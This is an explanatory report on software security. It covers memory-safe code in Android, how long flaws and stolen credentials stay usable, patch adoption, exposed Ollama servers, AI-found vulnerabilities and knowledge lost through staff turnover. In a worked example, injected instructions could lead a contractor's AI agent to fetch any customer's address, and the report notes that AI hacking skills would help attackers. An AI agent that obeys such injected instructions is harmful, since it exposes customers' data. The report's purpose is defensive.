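Android is the best evidence that more new code doesn't have to mean more flaws. Many of its most serious vulnerabilities used to be memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. C and C++ allow such mistakes, while memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them. From about 2019, the Android team wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place.

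Google reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the lower share is not just the result of an increase in other flaws. Google estimates the 2024 number at 36.

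The lifetime formula explains much of the drop. If the team had stopped adding memory-safety flaws in 2019, a mean lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut the yearly number from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The actual number came close to that even though the team was still writing new C++ code, so something else must also have helped. Google mentions its parallel work on making the old code safer.

Other kinds of flaws increased by roughly 60%, from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. These estimates are based on 223 flaws being 76% of the total in 2019 and 36 being 24% in 2024. Google's simulation, which uses numbers similar to Android's, has code doubling every six years, or growing by 78% in five. At that rate, the other flaws grew nearly as fast as the code. The total still fell by about half because the new languages were so effective at removing one class of mistake.

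Vander Stoep reports one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which the team caught before release. Android's C and C++ code had about 1,000 flaws per million lines, so he concludes that Rust has reduced the rate more than a thousandfold. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even with four or five more, the rate would still be nearly a thousand times lower. A more serious problem is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, so the difference may shrink as the Rust code ages.

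The safer code did not slow the developers down. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google promotes Rust, and its developers may choose it for cleaner, newer parts of the system, so the language may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results count against the view that a team can write code faster only by making it less safe.

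AI developers can't expect the same gain everywhere. Much of the code that connects models to tools is in Python, which already prevents most memory mistakes, and the coding mistakes that Shifat and colleagues found most often don't involve memory. Rust wouldn't stop a program from running a model's output as a command, for instance. It would help more in the libraries underneath. A memory-safe image decoder would protect every model server that accepts pictures, and Vander Stoep reports that Chromium has already replaced its PNG decoder with one written in Rust.

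## How long flaws and stolen credentials stay usable

A repaired image decoder protects the support assistant only once it is running on the appliance maker's server. The exposure window lasts until then, and different people control different parts of the delay.

### The stages of an exposure window

| Stage | Who controls its length | How complexity or change lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| From introduction to discovery | Whoever searches the code: maintainers, researchers or attackers | There is more code to search, and some mistakes show only when someone reads distant parts together |
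| From discovery to disclosure | The finder and the maintainers | Several projects may contain copies of the flaw and have to agree on a date |
| From disclosure to a fixed release | The maintainers | They have more versions to repair and more tests to run |
| From the fixed release to its adoption | Each team that uses the software | Intermediate packages have to update first, and a new version may break other code |
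| From adoption to removal everywhere | The people who run the servers | Old containers and forgotten test machines keep the faulty version |

The order can vary, since maintainers often release a fix before they disclose the flaw. Delays also add up along a chain of dependencies. Suppose the assistant's model server uses an image package that uses a faulty decoder. If the image package, the model server and the appliance maker in turn each take 30 days to adopt the fix, the assistant stays exposed for 90 days.

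*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 recorded flaws in Maven, a registry of mostly Java packages. Much AI software is written in Python, so the figures are only a guide to it. Of the 593 flaws with complete dates, 82% had a fixed release before they appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. The other 106 were listed there before a fix was available. The high-severity flaws among them typically went about eight weeks without a fix after being listed.

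The users' delays were longer. Hasan and colleagues found 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fixed release, and 85% of these came after disclosure, with a median delay of 88 days. Most of that time passed before anyone proposed the update. In a sample of 171 proposals and their linked discussions, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects therefore seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance rather than in response to the disclosure.

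Projects that set up Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, to propose every new version of a dependency adopted fixes a median of 10.4 days after release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Teams that configure such a tool may be more careful in general, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Both figures exclude projects that never updated.

### How quickly attackers and defenders move

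Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days for the latest period, meaning that attacks typically began a week before the patch was released.

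Security Boulevard's *Mean time to exploit has gone negative* (2026) reads too much into an average when it concludes that a team following the usual patching steps will finish after the attacker is already inside. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is also −7 days, yet prompt patching would have prevented nine of the ten exploits. The measure also covers only the flaws that attackers use, which are a minority.

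Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw very soon after it is disclosed. Security Boulevard reports that they exploited one in LiteLLM, the model gateway, within 36 hours of its security advisory. It also cites a Reuters report that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was considering cutting its usual deadline for patching known-exploited flaws from two weeks to three days.

Few organisations would meet a three-day deadline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports figures for about 13,000 organisations from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. These organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known-exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. In the same study, 31% of breaches began with exploited flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the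 first time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours, but gives no method for this claim.

Figures from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records, suggest that defenders have not slowed down. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it has held steady at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer, probably because it runs until an organisation has patched its last affected machine. The workload grew from 68.7 million instances of known-exploited flaws to 527.3 million in four years. The published totals imply that about 45% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw at the start of the period, compared with 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Defenders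 therefore fixed a larger share within 28 days than four years earlier, but the number left open rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi's recommended solution is automated patching, which Qualys sells.

### Outdated AI servers on the public internet

The model server Ollama has no built-in sign-in. A normal installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but the standard instructions for running it in a container open it to the network. Anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models at the owner's expense or delete them.

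In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many Ollama servers strangers could reach. They scanned Ollama's usual port on every IPv4 address daily from February 2025 to February 2026, though three scans failed. For each server that answered, they recorded its models and, after the first nine days, its Ollama version. They found 10,473 servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last.

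Larger totals count addresses seen over time, not the number online at once. Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 addresses during the year, a quarter of them on a single day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a running total of 175,108 from a separate scan.

Few operators updated their servers in place. For five flaws with known fixes, Xu and colleagues listed the addresses that ran an older version at the start and checked them again on the last day. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had moved to a fixed version, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even among the addresses that remained, at most about 8% had updated.

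The share of outdated servers nevertheless fell for some flaws. After a fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass access controls, the share dropped from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers ran newer software. Frequent replacement can therefore shorten exposure if people install a current version each time, but they often don't. The share of servers running versions with a 2024 flaw that lets attackers run commands rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year.

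An old version number doesn't prove that an attack would work, since other settings may block it. A server that updates and changes its address at the same time looks like one that vanished, so the study may miss some updates. Some addresses could be decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers.

### Why a stolen key outlives the package that stole it

PyPI could stop new downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases within minutes because every installer fetched them from a few centrally controlled places. Deleting the package doesn't remove the thief's copies of the stolen credentials, and no single party can cancel them all. Amazon can cancel an AWS key, GitHub can cancel a GitHub token, and the appliance maker has to change its own database password, but each must first learn of the theft.

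GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the best available figure for how long leaked credentials stay usable. The company collected working credentials that people had accidentally published in 2022 and retested them. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026, so owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials in that year. At that rate, halving the number that still work would take more than seven years.

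GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its figures cover accidental leaks. Keys exposed in a known attack probably stay usable for less time on average, because their owners have more reason to cancel them. But an owner may notice a leak and still not cancel the key, as happened at LiteLLM.

Complete revocation after a theft takes several steps:

1. List everything the malicious code could have read on each affected machine, including settings files, saved browser logins and accounts of people who have left.
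2. Find out who issued each credential and which programs depend on it.
3. Create a replacement, move the programs to it and cancel the old credential. Replacement alone leaves the thief's copy working, the mistake behind the Trivy compromise.
4. End open sessions and cancel any new keys or accounts that the thief could have created.
5. Search the logs for use of the stolen credentials. Kutscher notes that some intruders stay for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90.

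A small gap in the inventory can defeat the effort. Suppose an affected server could read 40 credentials and the team has a 95% chance of knowing about each one. The chance that the team knows about all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average it misses two, and one of those may give access to the order database.

A team without a full inventory can ask each cloud provider and code host for a list of active keys and cancel every key created before the theft. Programs that used an undocumented key will then stop working, which shows the team where the key was. According to GitGuardian (2026), the risk of such outages is one reason teams leave leaked credentials valid, but the most common reason is that security teams lack a repeatable process for dealing with leaks. It is also difficult to confirm that a cancelled credential no longer works. By GitGuardian's count, vendors offer no way to check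 this for about 46% of critical secrets.

### Whether to update at once or wait

A team that installs new releases as soon as they come out fixes known flaws sooner but may also install a malicious release before anyone notices it. Since July 2025, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has let teams set a waiting period, or cooldown, for new releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. In the first ten months, 135 of them (9%) adopted a waiting period, most commonly seven days. The study did not test whether waiting prevents attacks.

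LiteLLM had both problems in 2026, which allows a rough comparison. Suppose the appliance maker runs a LiteLLM gateway that anyone on the internet can reach, and the maker's build pipeline either takes the newest release or waits seven days.

The malicious releases were on PyPI for 40 minutes on one day in March and 104 minutes on one day in October. A pipeline that ran ten installations at random times on each of those days had a 64% chance of fetching at least one malicious release. With one installation a day, the chance was about 10%. Waiting seven days before installing any new release would have reduced both chances to zero, because PyPI removed the malicious ones well within that time.

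If the fix for the known flaw came out with the advisory and attacks began 36 hours later, a team that updates at once avoids them, while a team that waits seven days is exposed to active attacks for five and a half days. Assuming, for illustration, that an exposed gateway has a 5% chance of a successful attack each day, the chance of at least one successful attack over that period is 1 − 0.95^5.5, or about 25%.

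On these numbers, waiting is much safer for the pipeline with ten installations a day and more dangerous for the pipeline with one. The two choices are equally risky if the daily chance of attack is about 17% for the first pipeline and 2% for the second. A gateway that only the company's own programs can reach has a lower chance of attack, which favours waiting. The comparison also uses an unusually bad year, since most packages have no malicious release in a given year, and many flaws are out of an attacker's reach.

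The team can also wait a week before installing ordinary releases but install a fix at once if an independent advisory confirms the flaw. This exception works only after someone publishes an advisory. Hasan and colleagues found that 43% of fixes in their sample carried no public sign that they concerned security, so a team could not recognise them when they appeared.

Waiting also depends on someone else finding the malicious code, as a user did in March and a security company did in October. If every user waited a week, security companies would have to find more of these releases on their own. Malicious code that stays hidden longer than a week would still get through.

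For most teams the choice is less urgent than it looks, because they already wait much longer unintentionally. A project that normally adopts fixes in about 10 days could wait an extra week and would still adopt them more than six times as fast as the typical project without Dependabot.

### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Language models can now find flaws much faster than people can repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. According to the update, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The skills that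 help defenders search code would therefore also help attackers.

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much a defender can gain. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. Mozilla writes the browser, repairs it and delivers the updates, so it controls nearly every stage of the period in which a flaw stays usable.

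Open-source maintainers have had more trouble keeping up, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By May 22, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to them and knew of 97 patches, according to figures reproduced in Openwall (2026). Anthropic said many more patches would follow, because most reports were less than 90 days old. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

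By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches on its public dashboard, so the patched share had risen only from 6% to 12%. Recent reports lower this figure, but even if all 629 patches were for the first 1,596 reports, about 60% of those would still be open after more than five months. Since May, maintainers had released about 3.2 patches a day, while Anthropic had sent about 21 reports a day. At that patching rate, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if the reports stopped.

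Some of the backlog is not dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and they may include false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is too minor to fix, or they may fix one without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but this presumably covers only the 75 flaws, out of 530, that they had patched by then.

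The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts the figures themselves. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the small number of patches strange and objects that the company withholds the details. Withholding details makes sense when anyone could still exploit the flaw. Security firms that Anthropic engaged have also confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, and many flaws have public records that name the project. The confirmed flaws are therefore probably real, but outsiders can't yet judge how serious the rest are.

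Checking findings also takes people. By November, Anthropic had reported about 13% of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws to maintainers, who also receive reports from many other people using AI tools. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, programmes at cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, and HackerOne, a company that runs rewards for bug reports, closed because they received more reports than people could handle.

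An unpatched flaw that Anthropic has reported privately becomes more dangerous if attackers get models that can also find it, or if someone publishes the details before a patch exists. The private report alone doesn't add to the danger, because the flaw already existed. In May, Anthropic expected that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, so maintainers may have only a limited head start.

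A patch creates a further risk for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of turning a flaw into a working attack. The flaws already published on its dashboard include some in Linux, the database PostgreSQL and runc, a program that starts containers. AI developers use this kind of software throughout their systems. If they take months to install the fixes, attackers can use each batch of patches to find more flaws to try against them.

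## What a team loses when engineers leave

A team can install a fix quickly only if someone knows which of its programs contain the faulty code and what the update might break. Often only one engineer knows this, and it isn't written down. Code shows what a program does but seldom why its engineers chose that behaviour, so the team loses some of those reasons when those engineers leave.

### How a missing reason becomes a flaw

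Suppose the support assistant's order tool checks that each order belongs to the customer who asked for it. The website has already checked the customer's sign-in, so this second check looks redundant. The engineer who added it knew that the repair contractor's agent also uses the tool, without going through the website. She leaves, and a year later her successor removes the check to make lookups faster. The tests still pass because they all go through the website. The contractor's agent can now fetch any customer's address, and so can anyone who injects instructions into it.

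A successor who doesn't know that all repair notes must pass through the program that removes hidden text can also add a source that bypasses it. The departed engineer may have been the only person who knew whom to call at the contractor. When someone reports a flaw in the order tool, the team first has to find out who uses it, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

Some parts of an AI system are especially hard to understand after the people who built them leave. A trained filter contains no description of what its makers wanted it to block. An engineer may add an odd sentence to a prompt after an attack, and a successor may delete it while tidying the prompt.

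Interviews with software teams confirm that such knowledge is often unwritten. In *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019), many teams described their requirements as ambiguous and poorly documented, so architects had to rely on individuals who knew the field. In three years, one interviewee had worked with three product owners, the people who decide what a product should do. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) summarises interviews by Robillard and colleagues with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies. Some people who left remained available for questions, but developers on temporary leave could cause the same trouble as those who had left for good, because nobody could reach them when a new problem arose.

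### Staff structure and failures in Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested whether the organisation of Microsoft's engineers predicted which parts of Windows Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries, with more than 50 million lines of code, and recorded failures in the first six months after release. They calculated eight measures for each binary. Several refer to its owner, the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits:

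- the number of engineers who had edited the binary and still worked at Microsoft;
- the number who had edited it and had left by the release date;
- the number of edits;
- the owner's level in the company hierarchy;
- the share of the wider organisation's staff who reported to the owner;
- the share of edits that came from the owner's wider organisation;
- the share of the binary's engineers who reported to the owner;
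- the number of organisations that each made more than 10% of the edits.

The researchers trained and tested a statistical model on 50 random splits of the binaries. On average, 87% of the binaries it flagged were failure-prone (precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone binaries (recall). In a comparison across all the binaries, its precision was 86.2% and its recall 84.0%, against 78.6% and 79.9% for a model based on code churn.

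This result doesn't isolate the effect of departures, because the model used all eight measures together. A selection procedure that drops uninformative measures kept all eight, so the number of departed engineers added some information beyond the other seven. The result doesn't show how much it added, or whether more departures predicted more failures once the other measures were accounted for. Both this model and the churn model also include the number of edits, which makes the contrast between them less sharp.

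A later study shows that such a model can predict defects even when no engineers have left. In *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (2015), Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues repeated the test on 4,855 functions from a large commercial database system. They had to drop the measure of departed engineers because nobody had left during the period they observed. The remaining organisational measures still predicted defects better than churn did, though the bugs developers had found before release predicted them better still.

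Nagappan and colleagues also counted failures of any kind, most of which an attacker can't exploit. Vulnerabilities are much harder to predict, and the models Zimmermann and colleagues built for Vista missed most of the vulnerable binaries.

A company can lose experience with its code even when people stay. Nagappan and colleagues found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each Windows Vista binary that had also shipped in an earlier version of Windows. Only two of the 31 had edited the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the previous release. Another 15 had contributed code to earlier versions of Windows, and the other 14 had no code in any released version. Most of the people changing an old binary were therefore new to it, even if they had worked at Microsoft for years.

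### Why studies of leavers and newcomers disagree

Three studies looked at leavers and newcomers separately and got three different results:

| Software | Staffing | With more leavers | With more newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching software at Avaya | Layoffs and outsourcing | More defects | No increase in defects |
| Google's Chrome browser | Fast growth | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
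| Five open-source projects | Constant arrivals and departures | No clear change | More bug fixes |

Audris Mockus published the Avaya study in 2010. Aranda's 2011 review of it, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that recent departures were associated with a higher probability of defects that customers noticed. Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although technical complexity mattered more. That figure covers several kinds of change, so departures alone account for less. Aranda suggests that newcomers did no harm because they were given simple tasks at first.

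*Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) applied Mockus's model to Chrome, using directories of code instead of single files. Directories had more defects when they had more co-owners or when their developers had less expertise. After adjusting for the number of co-owners, the researchers unexpectedly found fewer defects in directories with more leavers and more joiners.

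The adjustment may have produced part of this result. If it divided the number of leavers by the number of co-owners, two leavers would count as 0.5 in a directory with four co-owners and as 0.05 in one with forty. The directory with forty co-owners is also likely to have more defects, so a low share of leavers would coincide with many defects even if departures had no effect. The model includes the number of co-owners as a separate factor, which should remove most of this distortion, but perhaps not all.

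*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) split each project into modules and compared two consecutive six-month periods before a release. Newcomers to a module had changed it in the second period but had changed nothing in the whole project in the first. Leavers had changed the module in the first period but nothing in the whole project in the second. Stayers had changed the module in both. The researchers added up the lines each group had added or deleted, then compared these totals with the number of bug fixes per line of code after the release. They identified all 719 fixes by hand.

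The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlations. An interval that lies entirely above zero is good evidence that the two quantities rise together.

| Project | Modules | Newcomers' changes | Leavers' changes | Stayers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.JS | 26 | 0.12 to 0.69 | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | 29 | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
| Jenkins | 60 | 0.30 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
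| JQuery | 23 | −0.02 to 0.73 | −0.40 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | 46 | 0.09 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

In three of the five projects, modules that newcomers changed more also had more bug fixes. Changes by developers who left showed no such link in any project, but changes by those who stayed showed it in four, which suggests that busy modules have more bugs whoever works on them. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the effect of newcomers from the effects of module size and the number of developers, but their models fit the data too poorly to use. They also warn that the study doesn't show who introduced the bugs.

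Even the correlations depend on which program is used to read a project's history. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis with data from four other programs. They counted the newcomer result as confirmed if the interval lay above zero in at least three of the five projects. The original data and the data from one of the four programs met this test. With the other three, the interval was above zero in only two projects, so they call the conclusion "not stable".

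Two programs missed most of Ansible's modules because they recognised Python files by their extensions, which many of Ansible's files lacked. Another cause was that other programs counted work on every branch of the code instead of only the main one.

The replication weakens the newcomer result but doesn't reverse it. For Jenkins, the program that confirmed the result gave an interval of 0.02 to 0.55, and one that didn't gave −0.03 to 0.55. The two estimates are nearly the same, but only the first interval excludes zero. The replication weakens the contrast between newcomers and leavers more. In two of the programs that didn't confirm the result, leavers' changes also had positive intervals in at least two projects, so leavers did no better than newcomers.

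The three studies probably disagree partly because different kinds of people were leaving. In the open-source projects, at least 80% of developers at any time were newcomers or leavers, and only 8% to 19% ever became stayers. Most people who left had contributed briefly and took little unique knowledge with them. At Avaya the leavers were employees, and people who are laid off may have little time or reason to hand over their work. A company cutting staff may also cut testing, which would raise defects even if no knowledge were lost. Chrome's team was growing, so a leaver was more likely to have colleagues who knew the same code.

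Fast-growing AI developers resemble Chrome's team in this respect. However, an engineer who joins a competitor may not be free to answer a former colleague's questions.

### How many developers change a file

Research on vulnerabilities has mostly looked at how many people change a file, not at how many leave the team. It tests Linus's law, the saying that "many eyes make all bugs shallow", which *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) traces to the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. The opposite view is that too many developers make code worse, because those who don't coordinate break each other's assumptions.

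Meneely and Williams (2009) turned both ideas into measures of developer activity, calculated them from the change history of the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel, and compared them with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2010) describe the result as a statistical association between the measures and the vulnerabilities. Tests by Shin, Meneely and colleagues indicate how strong it is. The number of developers who had changed a file was the only single measure that met their target on the kernel at least half the time.

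A model that just meets that target flags 70% of the vulnerable files and 25% of the harmless ones, and leaves the other 30% and 75% unflagged. Because vulnerable files are rare, one can estimate how much likelier a flagged file is to be vulnerable than an unflagged one:

(0.70 / 0.25) ÷ (0.30 / 0.75) = 7

The link is therefore strong, but it may not be causal. More developers work on large files, and, as with churn, people may search such files harder. A team can use the number of developers to choose which files to check first, but it can't assume that having fewer people work on a file would make it safer.

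Turnover raises the number of people who have changed a file, even if the team stays the same size. Suppose three engineers look after a file and one of them is replaced each year. After six years, nine people will have changed it. A file that nine people edit in the same month would have the same count, but the problems are different. Nine people working at once form 36 pairs who may need to coordinate. With turnover, there are only three such pairs at any time, but the current engineers may be unable to ask the six who left. None of these kernel studies separates the two cases, so the evidence that turnover itself causes vulnerabilities is indirect.

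### Whether new people find what others missed

Newcomers might also make code safer. Someone who has never seen the order tool may ask why it trusts the contractor's agent, a question its regular developers no longer ask. Foucault and colleagues cite the theory that members of a team with no turnover end up sharing the same stale knowledge. Two findings give this view some support. In the Chrome study, directories with more joiners had fewer defects, and Paul and colleagues found that experienced reviewers missed more security defects, though those reviewers may have received harder changes.

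New people help only if they read the code. Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, notes that anyone can evaluate open-source code for security, but perhaps nobody has. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, gave the same explanation for several damaging flaws in open-source software, saying that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*).

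Formal code review ensures that someone looks at the code, but more review isn't reliably associated with fewer defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated an earlier study of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, using data from Chrome. In both data sets, the apparent effect of review changed greatly depending on which other factors the model included. Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well. Earlier defects, module size and authorship were most strongly associated with defects after release. The study covers defects in general, so it doesn't show whether review is more effective at preventing security flaws.

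Extra reviewers also can't easily replace missing knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who knows about the contractor's agent has a 50% chance of noticing that a change to the order tool is dangerous, and that each reviewer who doesn't know has a 2% chance. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of *k* uninformed reviewers notices is 1 − 0.98^k, so it takes 35 of them to match the one who knows. For a mistake that is visible in a few lines, each uninformed reviewer might have a 30% chance, and two would be enough to pass 50%. Adding new reviewers therefore helps much more with local mistakes than with mistakes that depend on the system's history.

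### Keeping knowledge in the team

Before anyone leaves, a team can estimate how much knowledge it might lose. Wilson (2021), in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, reviews a 2016 study of Avaya and Chrome by Rigby, Zhu and colleagues. The researchers adapted "value at risk", a loss that banks expect to exceed only rarely, to calculate "knowledge at risk" from the number of source files that leavers abandon each quarter. A second measure, expected shortfall, estimates the loss in a rare, very bad quarter.

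In the historical data, both projects were susceptible to losses more than three times the expected amount, and simulations based on that data produced losses more than five times the expected amount. A team that expects to lose track of 40 files in a quarter should therefore prepare to lose track of 120, and in an extreme case more than 200.

Losses are more uneven when people leave in groups. Suppose each of ten engineers has a 5% chance of leaving in a given quarter. If they decide independently, the chance that three or more leave is about 1.2%. If they all stay or all leave together, for example to start a company, the chance of losing all ten is 5%. Both cases average half a departure per quarter, so a team that plans only for the average would plan the same way for both.

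Another common estimate is the truck factor, the number of people a project could lose suddenly before it stalled. Rigby and colleagues found that simple versions exaggerate the possible loss. Their own measure still relies on file changes, and Wilson doubts that these accurately show who knows what, since an engineer can also learn a program by reading it or answering questions about it. The measure also counts all files equally, although losing the only person who understands the sign-in code matters more than losing the author of a test page.

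Teams have four main ways to reduce the loss:

- **Named owners.** Each component has one person who must approve risky changes, and a deputy who could take over. Nagappan and colleagues argue that without a clear owner, a team may struggle to decide on a risky fix or find someone to follow it up. An owner without a deputy makes the team more dependent on one person.
- **Shared review.** Wilson recommends pair programming, in which two people write code together, and regular code review, because both spread knowledge of the code. They help less if several people who know the same component leave at once.
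- **Written reasons.** A short note beside the code explains why it is there and what would make it unnecessary. Notes go out of date, so a test is better where one is possible.
- **Planned succession.** The team chooses a successor while the current engineer can still explain the work.

For the order tool, a note could state that the contractor's agent doesn't go through the website. A test could send a request for someone else's order the way that agent would, and fail if the tool returns it. The successor who removed the check would then have learned the reason for it within minutes, even if everyone who remembered it had left.

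Rigby and colleagues also tested a way to choose successors from the record of who else had worked on related code. Its choice matched the person who actually took over the file 34% to 48% of the time. That person was not necessarily the best choice, so the result is more useful to a manager as a shortlist. Successors reduced the expected loss by as much as 15%, while Wilson gives a reduction of about 25% in the median loss. Both figures can be true if successors help most in ordinary quarters, because a few very large losses raise the expected loss but hardly affect the median.

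Experienced people usually take over abandoned files. At Avaya, 81% of the developers who did so had at least a year of experience. At Chrome the share was 54%, and newcomers in their first quarter adopted 16% of the files. Hiring a replacement therefore isn't enough by itself, and the colleagues who take on the work have less time for their own components.

These figures come from simulations of past departures, and they measure the number of files rather than the number of flaws. None of these studies measured whether teams that adopt the four remedies have fewer vulnerabilities, so the security argument for them rests mainly on how missing knowledge leads to mistakes. The remedies take little enough effort to be worth trying without that evidence, especially for code that checks identities, handles credentials or controls tools.

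A team can use an engineer's holiday to find the gaps in its knowledge that her departure would leave. If the engineer responsible for the order tool is away for two weeks and answers no messages, her colleagues can write down every question they couldn't settle without her. When she returns, she can add the answers to the notes and tests.

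## Accounts, secrets and inside access when staff move

When an engineer leaves, her accounts may stay open. She could still use them, and so could anyone who finds her old password. People who change teams also leave old access open, which is easier to miss because they don't go through an exit process, such as returning a laptop.

### From the first day to the last

Suppose the appliance maker hires an engineer to work on the order tool. After a year she moves to the team that adapts and serves the language model, and two years later she joins a competitor.

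| Stage | Access she gains | Access to withdraw | What tends to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Company account, source code, a key the team shares for its test server, work messages on her own phone | Permissions her task doesn't need | Permissions copied from a colleague |
| Changing teams | Model weights, training machines | Order database, order tool's code | Her old permissions |
| Leaving | None | Account, open sessions, keys, tokens, devices | Shared keys, files on her phone, agents and scheduled jobs in her name |

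A new employee's excess access starts on her first day, when her manager asks for "the same access as the person at the next desk", which is quicker than working out what she needs. If that colleague has been there for six years, she gets every permission the colleague has accumulated in that time.

When an employee changes teams, her new manager requests the access she now needs. Nobody asks to remove her old access, because she will be answering questions about the order tool for a few more weeks, and then both managers forget. She, or anyone who steals her password, can now reach both the model weights and the customers' orders, though neither job requires both.

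By the time she resigns, some of her work runs automatically. A nightly job under her account copies repair notes into the search index, and a coding agent uses a token she created. If the company disables her account, the job may fail and leave the index out of date, and a colleague under pressure may switch the account back on. The agent's token may keep working, because some services treat a token as separate from its creator's account. The shared test key keeps working until the team replaces it for everyone.

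Agents are making this last step larger. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. This suggests how much of the activity in a company's logs may come from programs acting for a person. If an agent signs in as the engineer, an investigator can't easily tell which of them took an action. The figure doesn't measure how many agents would keep running after their owner leaves, since interactive agents presumably stop when nobody gives them work.

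### How fast AI companies hire and lose staff

The best figures on turnover come from outside firms that collect public career information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used self-reported LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at each company after two years. Those employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

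| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly headcount growth (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 | not reported | 64% |

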